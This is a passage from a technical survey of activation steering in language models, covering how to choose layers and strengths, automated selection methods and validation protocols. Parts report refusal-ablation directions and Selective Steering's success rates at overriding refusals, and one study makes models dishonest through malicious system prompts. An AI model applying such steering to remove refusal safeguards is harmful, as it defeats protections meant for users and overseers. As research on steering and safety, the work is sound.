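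Here μ<sub>+</sub> and μ<sub>−</sub> are the average positions of the positive and negative examples along the steering vector, and σ<sub>+</sub> and σ<sub>−</sub> are their standard deviations. If the averages are 4 units apart and each group has a standard deviation of 1, *d′* is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviations are 4 instead, *d′* is 1 and the groups overlap a great deal.

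Pairs can shift in the same direction even when the positive and negative examples are poorly separated. Suppose changing the answer from negative to positive moves the activation for one question from position 0 to 2, and for another from 10 to 12. Both shifts are +2, so the pairs agree perfectly. But the negative examples are at 0 and 10 and the positive ones at 2 and 12. This gives a *d′* of only 0.4 because the question's content affects the activation much more than the behaviour does. Both measures are therefore worth checking.

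Bhattarai and Alhanai's signal-to-noise ratio, a similar measure, predicted steerability in newer models. Bas and Novak, however, found almost no correlation between separation and trait scores across their 50 behaviours. These results may conflict because the studies measured success differently. Braun, like Bhattarai and Alhanai, measured how far the model's preference moved between two given answers, while Bas and Novak had a judge score free text. Steering could easily shift the model's preference towards a well-separated behaviour that is still hard to express in a whole answer, especially if the coefficient damages the text.

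The evidence therefore supports using separation to predict shifts in preference, but not the quality of generated text. A user who finds poor agreement or separation can expect unreliable steering. Even after a good result, the user still has to tune the strength, because neither measure provides a coefficient.

### Predicting the strength a latent needs

*Look Before You Steer* addresses strength directly, for SAE latents that affect refusal. The researchers tested each latent at coefficients up to 20 on 100 harmful prompts, and recorded the smallest one that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points:

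$$\alpha^* = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha) - B(0) \ge 0.10\}$$

where *B*(α) is the refusal rate at coefficient α. In Gemma-2-2B at layer 20, α\* ranged from 2 to 10 among the latents that reached this threshold. So even within one layer and one behaviour, the necessary strength varied by a factor of five.

The researchers compared α\* with how crowded each latent's neighbourhood is. Their main measure, neighbour density, is the average cosine between a latent's direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours in the same SAE. It requires only the SAE's weights, so a user can compute it without running the language model. In most settings, latents in crowded neighbourhoods needed smaller coefficients:

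| Model and layer | Fractional depth | Latents that reached the threshold | Rank correlation of density with α\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 20 | 0.77 | 88 of 100 | −0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 22 | 0.85 | 73 of 100 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 24 | 0.92 | Unreliable because text collapsed | −0.13 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 0.48 | 73 of 75 | −0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 36 | 0.86 | 54 of 100 | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 0.47 | 300 of 300 | −0.19 |
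| Llama-3.1-8B, 23 | 0.72 | 300 of 300 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, 18 | 0.50 | 98 of 113 | About 0 |

A likely reason is that adding one direction also adds part of every direction close to it, which helps when those neighbours also promote refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered latents were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer latents. If this explanation is right, crowding would probably help less, or even hurt, when the neighbours represented something else, but the researchers tested only refusal.

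In the smaller Gemma model, the prediction improved between layers 20 and 22 but failed at layer 24, two layers before the end. The researchers attribute the failure to the residual stream's larger norm there, which they say made the same coefficients about 2.5 times stronger. But they also describe steering as adding α times the latent's direction, and under that formula a larger norm makes the relative effect weaker. Unless they also scaled the coefficient by the norm, the cause of the failure is unclear. In the 9B model, the prediction weakened at layer 36 but didn't disappear, and almost half of the latents never reached the threshold.

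Even at its best, neighbour density ranks latents only roughly and doesn't give a coefficient. Combined with two other measures, it explained almost none of the variation in the size of α\*. A user could still use it to decide which latents to test first. In a larger SAE for Gemma-2-2B, neighbour density was a better guide (−0.44) than the change in refusal after a single steered run at a coefficient of 1 (−0.34).

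The method also estimates only the lower end of the usable range of strengths. A crowded latent may need less strength to cause refusals, but the neighbours that reduce the strength needed could also cause more side effects. The researchers left that question to later work. Their keyword test missed 42.5% of the refusals that an independent judge found, so many values of α\* are probably too high.

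### From one model to another

A steering method that works in one model may fail in another. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families and found that many showed no improvement and some got worse. Of the three methods it covered, only one, function vectors, adds a vector to the residual stream. Task vectors replace an activation with one recorded on worked examples, and DoLa compares the token predictions of different layers without changing any activations. The results are therefore a reason not to assume that a method generalises, but they provide little evidence about how well a coefficient for a CAA vector carries over to another model.

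For the layer, the best comparison comes from the refusal experiments of Siu and colleagues, where the effects were large enough that chance matters less. The two successful methods removed a difference-of-means direction instead of adding it:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}$$

where **d** is the refusal direction, rescaled to length 1. This operation, called directional ablation, subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along **d**, so it needs no coefficient. The affine version then adds back the average amount of **d** found on harmless prompts. The table gives the layer chosen for each method, with its fractional depth in brackets.

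| Model | Directional ablation | Affine version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17 (0.61) | 17 (0.61) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27 (0.75) | 25 (0.69) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 (0.54) | 19 (0.68) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 (0.38) | 14 (0.44) |
| Gemma-2-2B | No layer passed the limit on side effects | 14 (0.54) |

All three Qwen models have chosen layers in the second half of the network, while both layers chosen for Llama are in the first half. Raj found the same difference between Qwen and Llama when adding CAA vectors for other behaviours. This suggests that fractional depth carries over reasonably well between sizes of one model family, and less well between families. Layer numbers don't carry over. The best layers in the 3B Qwen model are 25 and 27, but layer 27 is the last one in the 7B model if numbering starts from 0.

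The evidence covers only one behaviour, and the two columns measure slightly different things. Directional ablation takes the direction from the chosen layer but removes it throughout the model, so the chosen layer is where the direction is best measured. The affine version removes the direction only at the chosen layer, so its layer is a better guide to where to steer.

Where the effects were smaller, the selected settings differed even between models of the same family. Siu and colleagues found that one method, LAT, gave the best balance between reducing bias and avoiding side effects at all three Qwen sizes. LAT finds the main direction of variation among differences between randomly paired activations, and applies such directions at several layers up to the chosen one. For implicit bias, the settings selected in the search were layer 7 and a coefficient of 3 for the 1.5B model, layer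 27 and −3 for the 3B model, and layer 7 and 2 for the 7B model.

### Moving the direction and resetting the coefficient

A steering vector can be reused unchanged in another model only if the two models' activations have the same number of entries. A base model and its instruction-tuned version usually meet this condition, since tuning changes the weights but not the architecture. The vector may still point towards the behaviour in the tuned model, but the strength it needs can change because instruction tuning often changes how likely the behaviour is before steering. The equation of Bigelow and colleagues represents this change in likelihood as a change in *b*, and a model that is less likely to show the behaviour before steering needs a larger coefficient.

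A user who moves to a model of a different width has to compute a new vector or translate the old one. One way to translate it is to run the same texts through both models and fit a linear map from the old model's activations to the new model's. The map can stretch or shrink the vector, so the user can't assume the old coefficient will give the same steering strength.

Even if a map between two models preserves a steering vector's direction perfectly, the coefficient may need to change. Suppose a vector of length 1 works at a coefficient of 8 in a model where the residual stream has length 20, a relative strength of 0.40. The map translates it into a vector of length 2.5 for a model where the stream has length 60. The old coefficient now gives a relative strength of 0.33, and restoring 0.40 requires a coefficient of 9.6.

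Matching the relative strength is a sensible starting point, but the second model may respond best at another value. On the truthfulness task of Xenos and colleagues, using Llama's best value on Gemma would make the steering 75% stronger than Gemma's best value. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian found with summaries that larger models can also tolerate stronger steering. A coefficient that is safe in a large model may therefore ruin the text in a small one.

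Steering for the same behaviour can have opposite side effects in different models. When Siu and colleagues steered to reduce intrinsic hallucination, Gemma-2-2B's answers to political questions moved to the left, while Llama-3.1-8B's moved to the right. Both models hallucinated less, so a user who checked only hallucination in the second model would have missed the difference.

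## Methods that choose the layer or the strength automatically

A layer or strength that works for one behaviour or model may fail for another, so computing it for each case would help avoid repeated searches. Some methods score every layer using the activations already recorded to make the steering vector. Others set the strength, either once for a whole model or separately for every token.

### Scoring layers from the training pairs

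Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025) designed the method in *LayerNavigator* for steering several layers at once. They acknowledge that single layers are easy to test on held-out data, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers.

LayerNavigator takes the activations of the positive and negative examples at each layer, standardises every entry, and adds two measures:

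$$S = D + C, \qquad D = \frac{\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{S}_b \mathbf{v}}{\mathbf{v}^\top (\mathbf{S}_b + \mathbf{S}_w)\, \mathbf{v}}$$

**S**<sub>b</sub> describes the variation between the averages of the two groups, and **S**<sub>w</sub> the variation within the groups. *D* is therefore the share of the variation along the steering vector that comes from the difference between the groups. When the groups are the same size, *D* equals *d′*² / (*d′*² + 4), where *d′* is the discriminability index, so a *d′* of 4 gives 0.8 and a *d′* of 1 gives 0.2. *C* is the average cosine between the steering vector and each pair's difference. The user steers the layers with the highest totals.

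Because the score is the sum of the two measures, a layer with good separation and poor agreement (0.8 + 0.3) scores the same as one with poor separation and good agreement (0.2 + 0.9), although the two layers might respond quite differently to steering.

*TopoSteer* instead scores each layer by how much the differences vary from pair to pair. It treats each standardised difference as a point and measures the total length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight lines that connects all the points. If three points lie at 0, 1 and 4 on a line, the tree has length 4. Moving all three by the same amount leaves the length at 4, and doubling the distances between them makes it 8. The method picks the layers with the longest trees.

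The paper proves that this score can rank layers in the opposite order to *D*. Suppose the variation between groups equals the variation within them, so *D* is 0.5. Doubling the spread within each group, with the averages and the standardisation unchanged, lowers *D* to 0.2 and doubles the length of the tree. The proof does not show that the layer with more spread is the better one to steer.

#### How much the scores help

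*TopoSteer* tests both methods on five Llama and Qwen models and six behaviours, adding raw difference-of-means vectors with a coefficient of 1. Its baselines include choosing random layers from the middle third of the model and ranking layers by *D* alone. The table gives the probability of the target answer, in per cent, averaged over the five models.

| How the layers were chosen | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
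|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| Separation (*D*) alone | 76.5 | 77.9 | 77.0 |
| Random, from the middle third | 76.6 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| LayerNavigator | 77.7 | 79.9 | 78.9 |
| TopoSteer | 78.0 | 79.3 | 79.4 |
| TopoSteer, directions only | 79.2 | 83.1 | 82.2 |

LayerNavigator beat a random middle layer by about one to two percentage points. TopoSteer's main score did no better than LayerNavigator, with seven wins, seven losses and a tie across the 15 combinations of model and number of layers. The paper's claim of ten wins holds only for a variant that first rescales every pair difference to length 1. Each behaviour had only 100 test questions and the random baseline used a fixed seed, so gaps of a point or less could be due to chance.

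The variant's success is hard to reconcile with the argument for the method. The paper criticises LayerNavigator's *C* because cosines discard the lengths of the pair differences, but the variant discards them too. With the lengths gone, the variant selects for layers where the pair differences point in different directions, which is roughly the opposite of what *C* selects for. Braun found steering more reliable when the pair differences pointed in similar directions, but compared behaviours rather than layers.

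Most of the variant's advantage also comes from one model, Qwen2.5-3B. Over the other four models, the variant averages 82.8% and LayerNavigator averages 82.3%. In Qwen2.5-3B, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 for conscientiousness, and steering there lowered the probability of the target answer from 69.4% to 51.6%. The variant chose layers 33 to 35, at the very end of the model, and steering there raised the probability to 84.9%. These figures cover only answers to two-option questions, so they don't show whether steering so late would work on longer text.

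The study's closest equivalent to a sweep is W2S-Multi (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026), which extends the single-layer predictor of Gadgil and colleagues. It steers candidate layers on labelled prompts and learns from the results which layers to use for each new prompt. Averaged over one, two and three layers, W2S-Multi scored 81.3%, compared with 78.9% for TopoSteer's main score and 78.8% for LayerNavigator. The variant reached 81.5%, but with Qwen2.5-3B excluded it trails W2S-Multi by 1.6 points. Testing layers by steering them therefore still seems more reliable than scoring their activations. It also took only modestly more computing time, 15.9 minutes for all six behaviours against 8.4 for TopoSteer. The time saved by TopoSteer would matter more for free text, where every test requires the model to write whole answers.

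These comparisons also have the same problem as sweeping layers at a single coefficient, and some of the gain from adding a second layer may come from the greater total intervention strength.

Independent evidence on LayerNavigator is limited. Le and Le found that rewording the training questions often changed its choice of layer, but one of them also co-wrote *TopoSteer*, which presents a rival method. No one outside the TopoSteer team has tested that method.

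#### Scores as a shortlist

The evidence for choosing a layer by separation alone is mixed. *Predictable Steering* (Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues) reports that *d′* reliably identified the best layer on five datasets in Gemma-2-9B-IT. With equal groups, *D* and *d′* rank layers in the same order on the same activations. In the TopoSteer experiments, however, ranking by *D* did no better than chance within the middle third of layers. Both results may be right, since the models and behaviours differed, but neither supports using the measure on a new model without checking it.

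*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* uses geometry only to narrow the search. It computes an alignment score for each layer from activations at the end of the prompt, before any steering. Layers with high alignment were more likely to steer well at a suitable coefficient. The user still has to test layers, but in a search over 32 layers and seven coefficients, keeping only the five highest-scoring layers would reduce the number of combinations to test from 224 to 35. This approach also tolerates errors better, because it succeeds if a good layer is anywhere on the shortlist.

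### Angles in place of coefficients

Vu and Nguyen's Angular Steering avoids the coefficient by rotating activations. The user supplies positive and negative examples, and the method computes a difference of means at every layer. It keeps the one with the highest average cosine to the others as the main direction, **b**<sub>1</sub>. A perpendicular direction, **b**<sub>2</sub>, comes from the main way in which the differences vary between layers. Together they define a plane, and the rotation is

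$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{P}\mathbf{h} + \lVert \mathbf{P}\mathbf{h} \rVert\,(\cos\theta\,\mathbf{b}_1 + \sin\theta\,\mathbf{b}_2)$$

where **Ph** is the part of the activation that lies in the plane and θ is the angle the user chooses. Everything outside the plane stays the same.

The angle has a fixed range, so a sweep from 0° to 360° covers every possible setting. It also has the same meaning within the plane for long and short activations, so the growth of the residual stream with depth is not a problem. But it doesn't fix the relative strength, because the size of the change depends on how much of the activation lies in the plane. For example, if two activations have length 100, with 10 units of the first and 50 units of the second in the plane, a quarter turn changes the first by about 14 units and the second by about 71, giving relative strengths of 0.14 and 0.71. Angles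 also can't be compared between models, since each model has its own plane.

*Selective Steering* modifies this method by rotating only at some layers. It projects the average positive and negative activations at each layer onto the main direction, and keeps the layer if the results have opposite signs:

$$(\boldsymbol{\mu}_+ \cdot \mathbf{b}_1)(\boldsymbol{\mu}_- \cdot \mathbf{b}_1) < 0$$

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both averages were near zero in the early layers, had opposite signs in the middle layers, and were still separated, but less strongly, in the late layers. The rule has no threshold to tune, but its cut-off at zero is somewhat arbitrary. A layer with averages of +4 and −2 passes, while one with averages of +9 and +3 fails, although the gap is 6 in both. A layer with averages of +0.1 and −0.1 also passes. The rule makes more sense for rotation than for addition, because a half turn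 swaps positive and negative values.

The paper attributes much of its improvement to preserving the length of the activations, which it claims Angular Steering fails to do. By the formula above, that claim is wrong. If an activation's part in the plane is (3, 4), with length 5, and the rest has length 12, the total length is 13. Rotating the part in the plane to 0° gives (5, 0) and leaves the rest unchanged, so the total is still 13. Angular Steering rotates *to* an angle, which lines up every token in the plane, while Selective Steering rotates *by* an angle, which keeps the differences between tokens. That difference or the choice of layers could explain the better results, but preserving length can't, because both methods do it. Preserving length also wasn't enough to prevent damage in Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments.

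When steering rotates the activation by an angle, the best angle can depend on how many layers are steered, because the rotations can add up. If the layers in between change the activation little, rotating by 20° at each of nine layers turns it by about 180° in total, and a tenth layer makes that about 200°. Rotating by 180° at two layers would bring the activation back to about where it started.

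#### What the tests found

*Selective Steering* reports tests of overriding refusals in eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using the best angle for each method. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the success rate was 13% for standard Angular Steering, 39% for an adaptive version of it, and 74% for Selective Steering. The paper's headline figure of a 5.5-fold improvement comes from this model. The gap was much smaller in two of the larger models, where the rates, in the same order, were 87%, 88% and 88% for Qwen2.5-7B and 74%, 78% and 78% for Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-9B, the largest model, the rates were 0%, 67% and 68%, so Selective Steering far outperformed the standard method but barely improved on the adaptive one.

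Selective Steering's advantage in retained knowledge was clearer in some models. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on 100 MMLU questions was 54% without steering, 54% with Selective Steering, 13% with adaptive Angular Steering and 0% with standard Angular Steering, which had made the text collapse. Replacing a coefficient with an angle therefore doesn't prevent collapse. Automated judges also scored the collapsed text inconsistently, with one putting the standard method's success rate in that model at 0% and another at 100%.

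These results are an outside test of Angular Steering, though the developers of a competing method ran it. They are less informative about the rule for choosing layers, because they include neither a layer sweep nor a fixed middle layer. The comparison with vector addition is also unreliable. Vector addition's success and refusal scores are identical to those of standard Angular Steering on all four measures in all eight models, which is very unlikely for two different interventions.

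### Searching within a quality budget

A simpler way to automate the choice of strength is to search in two steps. The user raises the coefficient until the output degenerates, which gives an upper limit, α<sub>max</sub>. The search then covers the coefficients below that limit and selects the one with the highest concept score among those that keep quality within a budget:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \arg\max_{\alpha < \alpha_{\max}} \text{concept}(\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(0) - Q(\alpha) \le b$$

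*Q* is a measure of quality, such as fluency, and *b* is the largest loss the user will accept. The first step needs little more than a count of repeated phrases, which tracked fluency closely in Louapre's experiment. This step also adapts to each model's scale, because the search range ends where that model's text breaks down. Only the second step needs a judge to score the concept.

The budget largely determines the result. In this invented example, fluency is scored from 0 to 2, and the text degenerates at a coefficient of 9.

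| Coefficient | Concept score | Fluency | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.95 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.80 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

A budget of 0.2 selects a coefficient of 5, 0.5 selects 6, and 1.0 selects 8. Siu and colleagues similarly found in a real search that removing the limit on side effects changed both the layer and the coefficient and made the intervention far stronger.

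Still, a budget is easier to choose than a coefficient. A user can decide how much fluency to give up without knowing anything about activation lengths, and can apply the same budget to another model, where the procedure will find a different coefficient if necessary. But the procedure selects one coefficient for all prompts, so it doesn't solve the problem of prompts that need different strengths.

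Fan, Cheng and colleagues, in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, try to shorten such searches. They train a predictor that uses the model's internal states after the first few generated tokens to predict whether steering will be too weak or too strong. The search can then move to another strength without waiting for a complete answer. The predictor reached a macro-F1 of about 0.7 out of 1, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms and gives each outcome equal weight. At that accuracy, the predictor can guide the search, but users should still check the final setting on full answers. Damage that builds up over hundreds of tokens may be hard to detect from the first few.

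### Adjusting the strength for each token

A fixed coefficient applies the same steering strength to every token, whether or not the token already expresses the behaviour. Several methods measure the current activation and adjust the strength accordingly.

#### In-Distribution Steering

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies the strongest push that keeps an activation within the range observed for the target behaviour. The method records the last-token activation for prompts on which the model already shows the behaviour and prompts on which it doesn't. At every layer, it computes the difference between the two groups' mean activations, **v**. It then reduces the activations to fewer dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation.

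In the reduced space, they measure how far an activation is from the centre of the positive group with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts distance in standard deviations and so allows for more variation in some directions than in others. The limit, ε, is the distance within which 95% of the positive examples fall. For each token, the coefficient is

$$\alpha = \max\{\alpha : d_+(\mathrm{PCA}(\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v})) \le \varepsilon\}$$

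This is a quadratic equation in α, so the method can solve it at every token without a search. If no coefficient brings the activation within the limit, the method uses the one that brings it closest.

Suppose only two components remain, the positive examples follow a normal distribution, and the steering vector lies along the first component. The next table shows how far past the centre of the positive group a token ends up along the first component, in standard deviations.

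| Distance from centre on the second component | Limit at 95th percentile | Limit at 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.45 | 3.03 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2.28 |
| 3 | 0 (limit out of reach) | 0.46 |

The final position doesn't depend on where the token started along the steering vector. In the first row of the table, under the 95% limit, tokens that start at −4, +1 and +4 move by +6.45, +1.45 and −1.55, so all three end at +2.45. The method therefore resembles clamping, except that it moves a token less far when the activation is unusual in another direction. The percentile acts as a strength setting, since a higher one puts every token further along the vector.

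The method also chooses layers. At each layer, Vogels and colleagues use the steering vector to classify the examples used to compute it, and they steer there only if the F1 score exceeds 0.7. A layer where the two groups of examples overlap will usually fail this test. Passing it doesn't show that steering there will work, since Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probes remained accurate in late layers where steering had almost no effect.

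Vogels and colleagues compared their method with CAA at coefficients of 1 and 1.5, and with MERA, a 2025 method by Hedström and colleagues. MERA uses a linear probe to predict the model's error, steers in proportion to that prediction, and does nothing when the prediction is below a calibrated threshold. The tests covered six models and seven tasks, including MMLU, spam detection and five safety-related behaviours. The table gives average scores on SPI, a measure of steering performance where higher is better.

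| Model | In-Distribution Steering | MERA | CAA, 1.5 | CAA, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

In-Distribution Steering did better on average than CAA at either fixed coefficient (1 or 1.5) in all six models, which is good evidence that adapting the strength works better than using one of these two values everywhere. These results aren't evidence that it beats a tuned coefficient, because CAA did better at 1.5 than at 1 in every model and might have improved further at a larger value.

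The method scored poorly on MMLU despite staying within the observed range. It scored −0.28 in the smaller Qwen model and −0.49 in the larger one, compared with −0.03 and 0.04 for CAA at 1.5. An activation can look normal for the target behaviour and still lead to a wrong answer, particularly if the examples differ in ways unrelated to that behaviour. Vogels and colleagues also report that the method gives the best compromise between steering performance and perplexity, but all the results for it come from its developers.

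#### Steering only where a detector responds

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering, a 2025 method by Ferrando and colleagues, learns scaling factors that depend on both the input and the layer. It steers strongly only where it detects the unwanted behaviour. For example, if the coefficient were a detector's estimated probability of toxicity multiplied by a maximum of 10, a token with a probability of 0.9 would get a coefficient of 9, and one with a probability of 0.05 would get 0.5. Ordinary text would then change little, even with a high maximum.

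The method therefore depends on the detector's accuracy. If the detector misses a token that needs steering, the method barely steers it, and if it flags harmless text by mistake, the method steers that text at almost full strength. A detector trained on one kind of text may also do worse on another. Lowering the maximum strength reduces the damage from false alarms but weakens steering where it is needed.

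*Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* fits a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to activations from honest and dishonest answers, and uses its weights as the steering direction. The steering coefficient is scaled so that 1 equals the distance between the averages of the two groups along that direction. The classifier also supplies a decision boundary, and two of the paper's methods steer only the tokens that fall short of a threshold.

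One of these methods, Steer-to-Target-Projection, moves such a token to a chosen position along the direction. The other, Steer-to-Mirror-Projection, is named for moving it to the mirror image of its position. Suppose the boundary is at 0 and the target at 2. A token at −1 moves by 3 under the target method, and by 2, to +1, under the mirror method if the mirror lies at the boundary. A token at −4 moves by 6 under the target method and by 8 under the mirror method, so mirroring pushes hardest on the tokens furthest away. Neither method moves a token at +3, while a fixed coefficient would push it further.

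The researchers tested these methods on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, using malicious system prompts to make the models dishonest or dismissive. Both selective methods and steering with a fixed coefficient largely restored the desired behaviour and kept the text coherent, but the selective methods preserved more of the models' general abilities and caused less repetition in long conversations. This supports not steering tokens that are already on the right side, at least when the unwanted behaviour comes from a prompt that the researchers wrote.

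The boundary comes with the classifier, so it needs no separate search. They therefore describe it as adding no hyperparameter tuning, but it still depends on the training examples and on how strongly the regression penalises large weights. Individual tokens also vary more than averages over whole answers, so a boundary that separates answers well may misclassify many tokens.

#### Other ways to vary the strength

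*REAL* uses one relevance score to choose both where to steer and how strongly. For each layer or attention head (one of the parallel attention units within a layer), it trains a network that compresses activations into a limited set of codes. The score measures how well these codes distinguish answers that show the behaviour from those that violate it. The developers tested it on eight Llama and Qwen models and nine datasets. Using a single score is convenient, but an error in it affects both the location and the strength of steering.

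Changing the coefficient sometimes does little to change the strength. In DIRECTER, the effect of the scaling factor saturates, so the method varies the number of steered layers instead. This restores some control, but only in steps of one layer, and going from one layer to two can double the total strength. The result also depends on the order in which the method adds the layers.

### The settings that remain

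Each method replaces one choice with others, though some of the new ones come with defaults.

| Method | What it chooses | Settings it adds | What the user still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator | Layers | 1: number of layers | Coefficient |
| TopoSteer | Layers | 2: number of layers, whether to keep lengths | Coefficient |
| Angular Steering | Main direction | 2: angle, second direction of the plane | Layers |
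| Selective Steering | Layers | 2: angle, second direction of the plane | None |
| Two-step search | Coefficient | 3: sign of degeneration, quality measure, budget | Layer |
| In-Distribution Steering | Layers and coefficient | 3: percentile, number of components, F1 threshold | None |
| Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering | Strength by input and layer | 2: detector, maximum strength | Steering method |
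| Steer-to-Target-Projection | Push for each token | 2: threshold, target position | Layer |

The number of settings matters less than how much the results change when one of them changes. TopoSteer is the clearest case of a method that shifts the sensitivity to another setting without removing it. When it chose two layers in Qwen2.5-3B, keeping the lengths of the pair differences gave a target probability of 60.9%, and discarding them gave 77.6%. That gap is larger than any average gain in the study, and the user cannot know in advance which version will do better.

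In-Distribution Steering gives more reason to think that sensitivity can be reduced. Its limit is set in standard deviations, so it adjusts to the length and spread of activations at each layer, and the 95th percentile is defined the same way in every model. A fixed coefficient has neither property. However, the method's average score ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 across the six models, so a default that needs no retuning can give poor results.

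A fair comparison would vary each method's own settings over a reasonable range, measure how much the behaviour and text quality change, and then do the same for a plain coefficient. Vogels and colleagues partly do this by reporting results for other F1 thresholds. Without similar tests of the percentile or the number of components, it is uncertain how much the method's success depends on their default values. The same is true of the quality budget, although users at least know that this setting trades away text quality.

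## Testing a chosen setting before relying on it

A search picks the layer and coefficient with the highest score, so that score tends to overstate how well they will work on new prompts. To address this in the study of seven behaviours in four models, Raj fixed every choice before the final test. Raj also tested for lost capabilities as well as the behaviour.

### From a vector to a frozen setting

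The protocol has five steps:

1. Divide the questions for each behaviour into three sets, and build a CAA vector at every layer from one of them. For sycophancy, this set has 900 questions and the other two have 300 each.
2. Choose a layer on the validation set, with the two-stage search described earlier.
3. At that layer, measure the behaviour and three capability benchmarks at nine coefficients from −2 to 2. The benchmarks are MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a text).
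4. Among the coefficients that stay within a capability-loss budget, keep the one with the largest gain in the intended direction. Zero is always a candidate, so the outcome can be not to steer at all.
5. Freeze the layer and coefficient, then test them on the remaining behaviour questions and on new benchmark questions. A failure never leads to another search.

A coefficient is within the budget ε if

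$$\min_k \mathrm{LCB}\bigl[\Delta A_k(\alpha)\bigr] \ge -\varepsilon$$

where Δ*A<sub>k</sub>* is the change in accuracy on benchmark *k*, and LCB is the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. Raj tried budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. Suppose steering lowers MMLU accuracy by 0.8 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.3, and does less harm on the other two benchmarks. The coefficient fails the 1-point budget, although the measured loss is below 1 point, and passes the 3-point budget.

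Because the protocol chooses the layer before it measures any capability, it can miss a layer that gives the same gain with less damage.

### Which settings survived

Each budget had 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. The same setting was often the best under more than one budget, which left 109 different nonzero settings. Their behavioural gains carried over almost fully to new questions, so luck in the search contributed very little to them. The average gain was 12.5 percentage points on the validation questions and 12.4 on the test questions, and the rank correlation between validation and test gains was 0.945.

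Steering preserved capabilities less well. A setting passed the final test only if the confidence interval for its behavioural gain was entirely above zero and performance on all three benchmarks stayed within the allowed limit.

| Budget | Nonzero settings | Behaviour passed | Capabilities passed | Both passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
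| 5 points | 56 | Not stated | Not stated | 43 (76.8%) |

With the 1-point budget, the search selected no steering in 32 of the 56 combinations, and fewer than one in six of all combinations ended with a nonzero setting that passed.

The 15 settings that failed the 1-point budget may not have done real harm. Suppose a setting changes whether the model is right on 60 of 1,500 questions, with 30 changes in each direction. It does no harm on average, but the measured change in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the lower bound sits about 1 point below the measured change. This setting would fail a 1-point budget about half the time on one benchmark, and it has to pass on three. It would almost never fail a 3-point budget. Raj acknowledges that the cautious bounds may explain part of the low survival rate; larger benchmark samples would show how much.

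At the 3-point budget, 11 settings exceeded the limit and 7 lost their confirmed behavioural gain, including 3 that did both. Sampling error is a less convincing explanation for these failures. The benchmark with the worst lower bound was often MMLU in Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag in the other three models, so a user who checked only MMLU could miss the main loss.

### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

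Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on tasks not used to select them. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63% on average. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points, more than three times the budget for the protected benchmarks. Errors have more chance to build up on GSM8K because the model must write out an answer, whereas on the protected benchmarks it only compares given options.

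For 42 of the 56 combinations, the confidence interval for the change in GSM8K score included zero. This is weak evidence that those settings were harmless, because the test had only 64 questions, each worth 1.6 points. The average loss is better supported than any individual loss, though all the combinations were tested on the same 64 questions.

Steering also had less effect on the behaviour itself when the subject changed. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language-technology research and tested them on political questions, then did the reverse. Steering still moved the answers in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but the confidence interval excluded zero in only nine. In the nine cases with a confirmed gain on the original subject, a median of 46.5% of the gain carried over.

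The largest discrepancies appeared in free text. For each behaviour and model, a judge model scored answers to 24 prompts from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour. It was not told which answers came from steering.

| Behaviour | Steered to reduce it | Unsteered | Steered to increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

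Only sycophancy responded as intended in both directions. Steering could reduce refusal but not increase it. Hallucination rose whichever way Raj steered, which looks more like general damage than control. Braun and colleagues also found invented facts in strongly steered summaries. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings, so small differences in the table may not be reliable.

These averages also leave out the worst outputs. When Llama 3.1 was still generating text after 4,096 tokens, Raj removed that prompt's answers from all three conditions before scoring. This excluded 7 of 24 prompts when steering against refusal and 5 of 24 when steering towards hallucination. A setting can therefore pass three benchmarks even if the model fails to finish more than a quarter of its answers.

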